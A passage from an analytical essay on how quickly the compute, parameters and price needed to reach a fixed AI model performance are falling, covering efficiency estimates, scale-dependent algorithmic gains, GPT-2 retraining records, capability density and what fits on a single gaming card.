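The rates for individual performance levels are very unstable. One was 2 times a year and another about 30,000. The trend line for the higher rate begins with xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. About a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with perhaps a tenth as much, too soon for the difference to come from a tenfold improvement in training methods. Leaving out Grok 3 and Llama 3.1's largest model lowered the weighted average from 57 to 44 times a year but left the median at 16, so the median is the better number to use.

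Ho, Denain and colleagues tried a similar direct method in an appendix. They found that the compute needed for a fixed performance fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10, but they trusted these results less than their main estimate. The MIRI researcher objected that the main estimate depends on even fewer models. Both concerns are reasonable, and neither method has enough data to settle the matter.

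### Why the answers differ so much

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyzes 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025. It splits each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, into the effects of training compute, release period and developer, plus an unexplained remainder. Ten times more compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, enough to lift a score of 50% to about 69%. Dividing any of the other effects by 0.79 gives the number of tenfold increases in compute that would change the score equally.

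Their data contain something close to each of the competing rates.

Progress shared by the whole field cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.5 between the first period and the last. The midpoints of those periods are about 20 months apart, so the compute needed fell by a factor of roughly 3.5 a year, close to the 2024 study's rate.

The smallest training run that reached a fixed score shrank faster. Among ten major developers, the compute needed to score 15% (after correcting for guessing) fell 50-fold. The first model had reached that score by January 2023, so the drop took at most about 26 months, a rate of at least 6-fold a year. When Mertens and colleagues included smaller developers, the drop was close to 8,000-fold, or at least 60-fold a year.

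Much of the disagreement is therefore about whose progress to count. The first rate is for a typical developer whose own skill stays the same, and the last is for whichever model reached the given performance with the least training compute.

The lowest training compute among models at a given performance can fall without any progress in methods, simply because more models are released. Even among models from one developer, and after accounting for release period, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times more efficiently than those at the 10th. If this spread follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the most efficient of 10 models at a given performance will typically need about a ninth of the median model's compute, and the most efficient of 100 about a fortieth. The saving is real for someone who can copy the best recipe, but the minimum can't keep falling at that rate for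 long. Underestimating a model's compute can also lower the apparent minimum without any real saving.

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, also makes a model appear to need less compute, because the stronger model's training compute isn't counted in the smaller model's total. Ho, Denain and colleagues left out models they knew to be distilled, since they wanted to measure what a final training run achieves by itself. The MIRI researcher kept them in, reasoning that followers will normally have stronger models to learn from. That seems right for developers who are catching up, but someone who has no access to a stronger model, or who wants to exceed every existing one, can't count on the same reduction in compute. The developer effects in the "Secret Sauce" study don't separate these two cases, because they include teacher models and good datasets along with better engineering.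 In that study, Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, while DeepSeek's were only 2.3 times as efficient.

Benchmark scores can exaggerate the fall in compute, because later developers can train with a particular test in mind and questions from older tests leak into training text. On a set of hard mathematics problems, Mertens and colleagues found that shared progress was worth 11 times the compute rather than 7.5, and that the spread between models was 186-fold rather than 41-fold. They suggest that some developers had targeted mathematics. The 8,000-fold drop is also for a score of only 15%, so it is weak evidence about strong models.

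Compute still accounts for most of the performance of the best models. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the best early model's performance to compute, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best model in the last period. They report that compute at their frontier grew by nearly 5,000 times, far more than Epoch's trend implies for two and a half years. Part of the reason may be that their best model for the first period is Llama 2 70B, though GPT-4 came out in the same period. A weak starting point exaggerates the growth in compute, and probably the role of scale. Still, the general finding agrees with the 2024 study, in which scaling accounted for 60–95% of the gains.

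The most recent figure comes from Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The paper asks whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress without more chips or people. For this it needs a yearly rate of efficiency gains, and it averages four earlier ones:

| Source of the estimate | Yearly cut | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Prices for running open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware | 3.2 times | 1/2 |
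| Pretraining of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1/6 |
| Training of image classifiers | 2.5 times | 1/6 |
| Gains in language models that don't depend on scale | 1.1 times | 1/6 |

The pooled estimate is 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. It summarizes older work, so its date shouldn't give it extra authority. Half the weight is on the cost of running models, which Tadepalli needs but which is different from training compute. Averaging only the three training estimates in the same way gives about 2 times a year. The last row, from Gundlach and colleagues' work on where the gains came from, lowers that average a lot. The pool also omits the catch-up estimates of 16 to 60.

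Tadepalli cites another estimate, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), of about 3.6 times a year, with a 95% interval of 2 to 37. That wide range matters because the rate of efficiency gains accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's own answer, more than all the other inputs together.

For a developer without special advantages, a 3- to 4-fold fall in training compute each year looks like a reasonable estimate. For the known method that matches an existing model with the least compute, even if it uses help from stronger models, a fall of around 10-fold a year seems more likely. That rate could be much higher at some performance levels and for short periods.

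### What two years do to a chip count

An H100 running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed does about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days. Training GPT-4 in that time would have taken about 6,500 of them. The table shows how many H100s would be enough to reach the same performance in 90 days of training two years later.

| Yearly cut in compute | Cut after two years | Compute needed | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
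| 3 times | 9 times | 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 720 |
| 6 times | 36 times | 5.6 × 10²³ FLOP | 180 |
| 60 times | 3,600 times | 5.6 × 10²¹ FLOP | 2 |

The last row shows why it would be a mistake to apply the fastest rate to every level of performance. At 20 tokens per parameter, 5.6 × 10²¹ FLOP would train a model of about 7 billion parameters on about 140 billion tokens, a hundredth of the number Meta used for Llama 3. In the MIRI researcher's data, a line that starts with GPT-4 falls by a factor of 8.6 a year, which would reduce the requirement to about 90 chips after two years. That is still a reduction by a factor of more than 70, from a large cluster to a dozen eight-chip servers.

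Because the training compute needed for a given performance keeps falling, a rule that tries to limit a capability by counting chips would need a cap that also falls, by a factor of 3 to 60 a year according to current estimates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes algorithmic progress as one of the core difficulties in verifying such agreements.

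## Whether efficiency gains hold for small training runs

The yearly rates in the last section are based on the assumption that a better method cuts the compute needed by the same fraction for every training run, large or small. If larger runs save a larger fraction, a developer with a few chips gains less than those rates imply. Experiments can test this more directly than statistics on released models can.

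In the usual ablation, researchers replace one innovation in a modern recipe with its predecessor, retrain the network and measure how much more compute it needs to reach the same loss. If it needs 1.5 times as much, the innovation's compute-equivalent gain is 1.5.

### A gain that changes with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) defines the efficiency gain from a new method as a function of compute. If an old method reaches some loss with compute C, and a new method reaches the same loss with C/f(C), then f(C) is the compute-equivalent gain. If f(C) is 2 everywhere, the new method halves the compute needed for runs of any size. If f(C) rises with C, the method may save very little compute in a small run but a great deal in a large one.

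The team fitted a curve of the form L − E = A × C^(−α) to each network design, where α sets how fast the loss falls as compute grows. Setting the losses of the two methods equal gives

f(C) = (A_old/A_new)^(1/α_new) × C^(1 − α_old/α_new)

If the two exponents are the same, the gain is the same at every value of C. If the new method has the larger exponent, its advantage grows with C.

The old method that matters most here is the LSTM, the leading design for language before the transformer. An LSTM reads one token at a time and folds each into a memory of fixed size. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, on web text cut into pieces of 128 tokens. The exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers, so f(C) grows roughly as C^0.28. Each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the transformer's advantage:

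| Training compute of the LSTM | Compute-equivalent gain of the transformer |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 7 |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 26 |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 90 |
| 10²² FLOP | 340 |

Only the first row lies within the range of the experiments.

### Where the 22,000-fold gain went

The other innovations did much less. In a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, moving the normalization step (which rescales the numbers inside the network) to the start of each block gave a gain of 1.87x. Rotary encoding, a newer way of encoding word positions, gave 1.44x, and a newer activation function gave 1.17x. Changing the schedule for the size of the training steps gave less than 1.05x.

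Multiplying the gains from the individual changes predicts that the modern transformer should be about 3.4 times as efficient as an early one, but when the team reverted all the changes at once, they measured a gain of only 1.33 times. With the step from LSTMs included, the individual gains multiply to 21.7, but the measured total was 7.9. (Another passage of the paper gives 16.7 and 6.3, a similar mismatch.) The team explains the gap by saying that the parts of a recipe suit each other, so removing one does more damage than it would in an older recipe. The 1.33 is uncertain, though, because it comes from fitted curves, and the individual training runs give 2.7, which is not far from 3.4.

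So how could progress from 2012 to 2023 come to 22,000-fold, as Ho and colleagues' trend implies? At the scale of the experiments it doesn't. Even after adding estimates from other papers for mixture of experts (2), better data (3) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6), the 7.9 becomes only 76. Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolate their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the budget they use for 2023:

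| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 |
| Rebalancing model size and text, from Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's | 3.7 |
| Everything else they count | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

That leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Because the gains multiply, it is natural to divide the credit by logarithms. On that basis, the first two changes, which both depend on scale, account for 88% of the total. Epoch AI, which published the original trend, now accepts in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that much of the measured gain might come from a handful of scale-dependent changes, and that most of it might come from better data.

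This is mostly bad news for a developer who starts small. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the decade's progress in methods improved efficiency perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold they attribute to Moore's law over ten years. A developer who already uses transformers also has no further gain to make from replacing LSTMs. The paper illustrates this with a series of increasingly large transformers that all use the same methods. Their efficiency appears to grow 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers. GPT-4 was also a transformer, so only methods found since then can reduce the compute needed to match its performance.

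Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses a proposed international cap of 10²⁴ FLOP on the size of training runs, whose proponents expect the compute needed for a given capability to fall threefold each year. If much of that fall came from ever-larger runs, Forethought argues, a fixed cap would stay effective for longer than they expect, and the case for restricting research would be weaker.

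### How much weight the extrapolation can bear

The largest of these training runs used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6ND rule, so the 3,360 comes from extending the curves to about 65,000 times that compute. Over that distance, a small error in slope becomes a large error in the total. When the team changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the curve fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Without that fixed point, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The first range is fairer because the curves still agree with a measured loss, but it is so wide that coming close to 22,000 is weak evidence. The paper's abstract also gives a total of 6,930 for the same period, about twice the figure in the main text.

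The gap between transformers and LSTMs may also partly reflect tuning. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Better methods for training large LSTMs would shrink the gap. Gundlach and colleagues' figure for rebalancing uses the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. The same calculation gives about 2.3 rather than 3.7 with the constants refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues.

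The general pattern, that efficiency gains grow with scale, is more certain than the total gain. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) compares published figures for the compute used to train translation systems. One transformer matched or beat a system trained with 23 times as much compute, and a larger transformer came close to a system trained with 52 times as much. The second system used about 16 times the compute of the first, so the transformers' advantage grew at nearly the rate that the LSTM curves imply. The comparison is loose, because the second system combined several models and was not an LSTM. The gain from mixture of experts may also depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites estimates of 7-fold and 20-fold at much larger compute budgets, both rising with compute.

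Sanderson and colleagues also ran experiments of their own. They started from a scaled-down GPT-2 and added innovations, whereas an ablation takes them away:

| Addition | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (a smaller key-value cache) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
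| Sparse attention (each token attends to fewer others) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The combined gains are close to the product of the individual gains, which suggests that the overlap Gundlach and colleagues found depends on the starting recipe. The first three rows are also encouraging for small runs, where the gains were larger. The last two rows are harder to use. At 110 million parameters, Sanderson and colleagues report a lower final loss for both methods than for the unmodified network, which by their own definition should mean a gain of at least 1. They also tested only two sizes and stopped training long before the networks had finished improving.

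Compute-equivalent gain does not count time saved by moving less data. FlashAttention computes attention with less data movement but the same arithmetic, so its compute-equivalent gain is about 1. Yet it cut the larger network's training time from 484 minutes to 320, which lowers the cost for a developer who rents chips by the hour.

### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published by Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026, partly fills that gap. It reports experiments that used one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained networks on the combinations with compute budgets of 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The networks were compared on ten fairly easy benchmarks because losses on different texts aren't comparable.

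At 10¹⁹ FLOP, replacing GPT-2's recipe with that of OLMo 2, an open model, cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. Replacing the 2019 training text with a carefully filtered collection from 2025 cut it by a factor of 12. Making both changes cut it by a factor of about 15 over the six years, or 1.57 a year. Here too, multiplying the separate gains would overstate the combined gain, in this case about threefold.

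This makes the outlook for small runs better than the ablations alone suggest, because anyone can download the better text. The gain may be largest for small networks, which have little capacity to spare for low-quality text. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at low compute but did harm when compute was high enough. The result depends on the benchmarks used, which are mostly multiple-choice questions in English. The Pile, a varied collection rich in code and scientific papers, did worse on them than the 2019 text.

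These experiments all leave out two other sources of progress, distillation and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Distillation requires access to a stronger model. Reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to reason at length, works by rewarding successes, so a network that almost never succeeds has little to learn from. Forethought expects this stage to favor larger models, but acknowledges that nobody has measured the effect cleanly.

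### The record of retraining GPT-2

People have also been retraining GPT-2 in public for several years, and their results appear to show large efficiency gains for small training runs. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, estimates that the original 2019 training cost about $43,000, based on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. His program nanochat now trains a better model, as measured by CORE, a score that combines 22 tests, in 3.04 hours on eight H100s for $73 (quoted in Willison, 2026). The cost has fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

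Some of that is hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) roughly splits the total into 6-fold from cheaper computing, 8-fold from better data, 5-fold from better learning methods and 2.5-fold from software that uses the chips more fully. The essay presents this split as a sanity check, and its author says they have no experience training language models, so the four numbers are guesses chosen to multiply to 600.

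In 2024 Karpathy retrained GPT-2 on eight H100s with an earlier program, llm.c. This took a full day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*.

| Run | Hardware | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | 32 TPU v3 | 168 hours | $43,000 |
| llm.c, 2024 | 8 H100s | 24 hours | $672 |
| nanochat, January 2026 | 8 H100s | 3.04 hours | $73 |

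The first step mixes new chips with new software, but in the second step the time fell eightfold on the same chips. Part of that gain comes from better data, since nanochat only has to beat GPT-2's score and can use a different design and different text. In March 2026, switching to a different text collection cut the project's record from 2.76 hours to 2.02. Apidog's *Train your own ChatGPT*, a post on a software company's blog, reports a later time of 1.65 hours.

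These results are consistent with scale-dependent changes being important, because they start from a different baseline. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the record begins after the switch to transformers, the largest gain in Gundlach and colleagues' account. The second largest gain, from rebalancing model size and the amount of training text, hardly applies either. Three hours on eight H100s at 40% of peak speed is about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and their formula gives almost no gain from rebalancing near that budget.

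A second contest is harder to reconcile with slow progress at small scale. In the modded-nanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a 124-million-parameter network, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text as quickly as possible using eight H100s. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the time fell from 45 minutes with llm.c in 2024 to 3 minutes by January 2025, and later to 140 seconds. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) reports a record of 81.2 seconds by May 2026.

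That is a 33-fold gain in about two years, none of it from newer chips and little of it likely to come from better data. Faster software explains some of the gain, but if the 2024 run already used 40% of the chips' peak speed, perfect use of them could speed up training by at most a factor of 2.5. Some 8-bit arithmetic raises that limit a little. Most of the remainder, roughly tenfold, should then be a reduction in the arithmetic needed, well above the factors of 1.33 or 2.7 that Gundlach and colleagues measured for improvements to the transformer. However, their study only covers methods up to 2023, and the speedrun uses several newer ones, including the Muon optimizer.

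The contestants also tune everything for one network size and one target loss, which can easily produce savings that don't carry over to other sizes or targets. At least some have carried over, since Karpathy credits the speedrun with many of nanochat's improvements. New savings on this task now seem harder to find. The May record came after dozens of failed experiments and was 0.6 seconds faster than the one before it.

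## The size and memory needed to run a given performance

The memory and arithmetic that a user's machine needs to run a model depend mainly on the model's number of parameters, so training with less compute doesn't by itself make a model easier to run. The relevant quantities are how many parameters a given level of performance takes and how fast that number is falling.

### Capability density

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measure how much performance developers get out of each parameter. They call this capability density:

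ρ = N̂ / N

N is the model's actual number of parameters. N̂ is its effective size, the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. Density is N̂ divided by N, so a 4-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

Finding N̂ requires a curve that relates the reference model's size to its score. The team couldn't measure this curve directly, because the networks they could afford to train do little better than guessing on most benchmarks. They built it in two steps instead. First they trained six networks, with 5 million to 828 million parameters, on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. They measured each network's loss on the correct answers to the benchmark questions, including worked solutions that GPT-4o had written, and fitted

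L = aN^(−α) + bD^(−β)

The loss formula is the one from Hoffmann and colleagues without the unavoidable loss E. The researchers then fitted an S-shaped curve from loss to score, using larger models that score above chance. To get a model's density, they work backward from its score to a loss, and from that loss to the size of a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens.

They measured the density of 29 open base models (models without instruction tuning) on five benchmarks of knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. Llama 1, released in February 2023, had a density below 0.1. Gemma-2-9B from Google and MiniCPM-3-4B reached about 3. The natural logarithm of the highest density rose by about 0.0073 a day, so the highest density doubled about every 95 days (ln 2/0.0073).

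The journal version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. That is a factor of about 11 each year (2^(12/3.5)). If the trend held, matching the performance of a 70-billion-parameter model would take 6.5 billion parameters after one year and 0.6 billion after two. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights would shrink from 140 GB to 13 GB and then to 1.2 GB.

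Released models give some support for a rate close to this. In September 2024 Alibaba released Qwen2.5-32B, which Epoch AI lists at 47% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 70% on MMLU-Pro. About eight months later, an 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek scored 61% and 74%. It was a quarter of the size and scored higher, while the Densing Law predicts that a model a fifth of the size would match the earlier scores. But the smaller model was trained on the outputs of a much larger one, and it reasons at length before answering.

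### How far to trust the elevenfold rate

The trend follows the densest model at each date, so it can rise just because more models come out. The trend for the smallest training runs has the same weakness. The rate of growth also changes over time. On MMLU alone, Xiao and colleagues found that density grew by 0.48% a day before the release of ChatGPT, or a little under sixfold a year.

Some of the increase also comes from longer training. Llama 1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, whereas the reference model is always trained on 1 trillion. The formula that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted implies that the extra text alone would raise the density of an 8-billion-parameter model from about 1.2 to 2.9. The comparison is rough because their constants describe ordinary text rather than benchmark answers, but it suggests that longer training explains a factor of two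 or three in the thirtyfold rise. Better data and methods, along with any tuning to the tests, presumably explain much of the rest.

The effective sizes are extrapolations, too. Gemma-2-9B's density of 3 implies an effective size of 27 billion parameters. That is over 30 times the size of the largest network in the reference series, with 20 times as much training text. The team checked that the curve from loss to score also worked for two models with tens of billions of parameters, but this doesn't test the step from size to loss. An error in the exponent α would change the growth rate as well as the individual densities. Some of the researchers work for ModelBest, and the team develops the MiniCPM models, which are among the densest in its own comparison.

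A higher maximum density doesn't mean that developers can shrink every model. Of the compressed models that Xiao and colleagues examined, only Gemma-2-9B was denser than the larger model it came from. The law also doesn't seem to cover factual knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found no gain in factual knowledge per parameter across 100 open models released up to June 2026.

### What fits on one gaming card

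In 2025, Epoch AI measured how many months the best open models that fit on a single gaming card were behind the best models of any kind.

Its size limit comes from a simple memory sum. At roughly 4 bits per weight, with some allowance for the format's overhead, a parameter takes 0.54 bytes. Epoch then sets aside about 7 GB for the key-value cache of a text of 8,000 tokens and 2 GB for the software. A card with 24 GB can therefore hold a model of about 27 billion parameters, and the 32 GB RTX 5090 can hold one of about 40 billion. The lag is the average distance in time between two trend lines, one through the best small models and one through the frontier:

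| Measure | What it scores | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | An average of several benchmarks | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | Difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Votes by people comparing two models' answers | 12.4 months |

The first three are not independent, because the index includes both of the other tests.

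EXAONE 4.0 32B, from LG's research division, is a typical case. It came out in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1, and scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond to o1's 75%, 82% on MMLU-Pro to o1's 84%, and 51 on the index to o1's 52. In an older and more dramatic case, Google's Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, outscored the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on GPQA-Diamond and LM Arena a year after that version's release. Epoch lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, which would make it 67 times the size of Gemma 2. But OpenAI has never confirmed that size, and GPT-4 was probably far from the smallest model that could have reached its scores.

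This comparison covers models up to August 2025, and there is little evidence on small models since then. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open models of any size have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones on its capability index. Small open models are a subset of open models, so their average lag on this index must be at least four months.

One candidate for the best small model of spring 2026 is the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4. According to Intelligibberish (2026), an anonymous website, it takes about 20 GB at 4 bits, generates more than 30 tokens per second on a 24 GB card, and ranked third among open models on the Arena leaderboard. If so, one gaming card could run a model close to the best open models of any size, at least by Arena ranking. However, the site is careless with its figures. It recommends another Gemma 4 model for 16 GB cards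 while stating that the model needs 18 GB.

### Tuned scores and long tasks

The usual objection to these comparisons is that developers tune small models to the benchmarks. Epoch raises it too, and expects the lag in practical use to be somewhat longer. In Epoch's data, Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, with 4 billion parameters, is listed at 61% on GPQA-Diamond, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, at 60%. On MMLU-Pro, Hunyuan-4B scores 52% and Claude scores 77%. Judged by GPQA-Diamond alone, a phone-sized model would seem to have caught up within ten months. The difference between the two tests might reflect tuning or a narrow strength, but either way Hunyuan-4B isn't a general substitute for Claude.

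Xiao and colleagues tried to limit the problem by testing only base models, because instruction tuning often uses examples that resemble test questions. This precaution now looks weak, because *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some public base models can reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked questions across 20 benchmarks, some models' scores fell substantially and the ranking changed. Large models can also memorize test questions, so leaks make the lag look too short only if small models gain more from them.

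Leaked benchmark questions can also distort the distance between models without changing their order. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) combined 4,605 benchmark scores into one capability scale and checked the benchmarks that tie older models to newer ones. Zhu could test nine of these, and six showed a pattern consistent with leaked questions. Dropping those six hardly affected the ranking, but it cut the measured gains in capability by about half in two of the three statistical treatments. Estimates of a lag in months or a ratio of effective sizes depend on these distances, so they can be wrong even when the ranking is right.

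People's votes on LM Arena are the best answer to the objection about tuning, because they show the same general pattern. Users bring their own questions, so developers can't train on a fixed set of answers, although they can train for a style that voters like. Small open models lag the frontier by about a year there, rather than seven months. The lag was also shrinking, since small open models gained 125 points a year and frontier models 80. But votes are an insensitive measure, because many everyday questions are too easy to reveal which model is stronger. In August 2025 the best small model was 79 points behind GPT-5, which means that people would still prefer the small model's answer about 39% of the time.

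Something similar happens on exams when scores approach the maximum. The best MMLU-Pro score in Epoch's data rose only from 84% with o1 to 87% with GPT-5, eight months later. EXAONE 4.0 was then 5 points behind GPT-5 on that test, but 18 points behind on the Artificial Analysis index, 51 to 69. Epoch repeated its analysis with a curve that flattens near the top and got very similar lags. Such a curve helps model the shape of the trend, but it can't recover differences in ability that the questions don't test.

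The gap might be wider on long tasks, in which a model has to use tools and recover from its own mistakes over many steps, but none of Epoch's four measures tests this directly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 test of six models on tasks from Epoch's real work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top scorers on its capability index. So a top index score doesn't yet imply competence at that kind of work, and a small model that matches an earlier leader's index score may well fall short of that leader on long tasks. A lag of 6 to 12 months is reasonable for exam-style questions, but nobody seems to have measured the lag for long tasks.

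### Longer answers in place of more parameters

Small models have caught up so quickly in large part because long reasoning lets them use more computation on each question without storing more parameters.

For example, a 32-billion-parameter model writing 20,000 tokens does about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, the same as a 640-billion-parameter model writing 1,000 tokens. At Epoch's 0.54 bytes per parameter, the smaller model's weights take 17 GB and the larger one's take 346 GB. If the two answer equally well, which isn't guaranteed, the longer reasoning saves about 330 GB of memory but takes more time. A model has to generate a chain of reasoning one token at a time, though it can run repeated tries in parallel. An RTX 5090 can read 17 GB of weights about 100 times a second, so the smaller model needs at least three minutes to write its 20,000 tokens.

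Long answers also fill the cache. Epoch notes that current reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per output, which would raise Epoch's allowance for the cache from about 7 GB to 16 GB. By the same calculation, the largest model that fits on a 32 GB card would then have about 25 billion parameters instead of 40 billion. On a 24 GB card, the limit would fall from 27 billion to about 11 billion.

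Newer designs need far less cache than this. Epoch's allowance comes to nearly 900,000 bytes per token, but Llama 3-70B, though too big for either card, needs only 164,000 at the same 8-bit precision. Qwen3.6-27B needs even less. With its weights at 4 bits and 2 GB for the software, a 32 GB card would have room for roughly 230,000 tokens. For a model like this, memory isn't the obstacle to long reasoning that Epoch's calculation implies, but the time needed is still an obstacle.

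Models will probably write more text as they take on harder tasks. Epoch AI argues that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely because it teaches a model to make good use of longer outputs, and that harder tasks often need more steps anyway. A small network can complete these tasks only if it does each step reliably. If it gets each of 100 necessary steps right 99% of the time and can't detect its mistakes, it completes the task only 37% of the time.

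### Falling prices and rising bills

The price of running a model reflects both its size and the length of its answers, because providers charge for each token. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) used prices to measure how the cost of reaching a fixed score changed between April 2024 and November 2025. For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens it used on a benchmark by the lowest price per token available at the time. They then estimated how much the price of the same score fell each year, leaving out any model that was more expensive and scored lower than an earlier one.

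| Benchmark | All models | Open models | Open models, after allowing for cheaper chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3 times | 4.6 times | 3.2 times |
| AIME-style competition mathematics | 11.7 times | 4.7 times | 3.3 times |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 4.7 times | too few models | too few models |

The estimates are imprecise. The 90% interval for SWE-bench Verified runs from 0.7 to 32, so the price of performance on that benchmark may not have fallen at all. The open models are a better guide to technical progress because anyone can host them and competition keeps profit margins low. Their gain is about threefold a year after removing the effect of cheaper chips.

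That is much slower than the elevenfold yearly cut in parameters that the Densing Law implies. Longer answers could explain the difference. According to Epoch AI, average output length grows 2.2-fold a year for ordinary models and fivefold for reasoning models. Dividing 11 by these rates gives 5 and 2.2, on either side of the threefold gain. This is only a plausibility check, because the studies cover different models and tests. But it fits the view that developers have partly made up for fewer parameters with longer answers, and that counting parameters alone overstates how much cheaper a given performance has become.

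Other estimates of the fall in price vary as widely as those for training compute, and for a similar reason. Epoch AI put the fall at 13-fold a year in September 2026. Zhu found that the price per token at fixed quality fell by only about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, between January 2025 and July 2026, and not at all in the last six months. Zhu's index covers list prices across the whole market, while the faster estimates track the cheapest models that reach a given score. The cheapest models are more relevant to someone who wants to run a known capability on modest hardware, but Zhu reports that prices at the bottom of the market fell more slowly in these data than in earlier studies.

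Although a fixed level of performance became cheaper, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the record-holding model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Higher spending explains some of the apparent progress. When the team held the cost of running the test fixed, the yearly improvement among the most cost-effective models fell by about half on GPQA-Diamond, but by only about 15% on the mathematics test. The GPQA-Diamond result depends on which models are included, because the adjustment made no difference among the seven models that set new records.

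Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, disputes the claim that these bills will make automation unaffordable. It argues that the cost per task has risen because models now complete longer tasks. At the task length where current frontier models succeed half the time, they cost about 3% as much as a human would, and that share hasn't grown. This is reassuring for a company that can rent as many chips as it needs, but someone with a single gaming card has to wait longer for longer tasks. At 100 tokens per second, a 10-million-token task would occupy the card for about 28 hours.

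## How much a model of a given size can know

Small models have caught up quickly on exam questions, but not on factual recall. Part of the reason is that a model can use one rule to answer many questions, but a fact to answer only one. A model that has learned how to multiply can handle numbers it has never seen. No rule gives the year a particular museum opened, so a model that answers from memory has to store that year in its parameters.

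### The bits in a fact

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, by Bojie Li of the startup Pine AI, uses founding years as an example. If a model can only place an institution's founding within a 500-year range, storing the exact year takes about 9 bits, because picking one of n equally likely possibilities takes log₂ n bits. A better model might narrow the range, for instance by learning that most museums are fairly recent, but it would still have to store the remaining information separately for each museum.

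If there are F independent facts of b bits each, and a network stores c bits per parameter, then the network needs

N ≥ F × b / c

parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, a billion founding years would take 4.5 billion parameters.

Better methods might raise c, but only up to a limit, because a parameter that occupies 8 bits of memory can't store more than 8 bits of information. Storing a billion founding years therefore takes at least 1.1 GB, however the model is trained. The minimum number of parameters depends on how close real networks come to that limit.

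### Measuring the capacity of a network

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much a model can know by using invented biographies. A program randomly assigned each person a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and the networks were trained on ordinary English sentences about these people. The number of possible values is known exactly, so the information in each person's details can be calculated. It is about 48 bits, plus a few for the name. The city where the person works adds almost nothing, because it follows from the employer.

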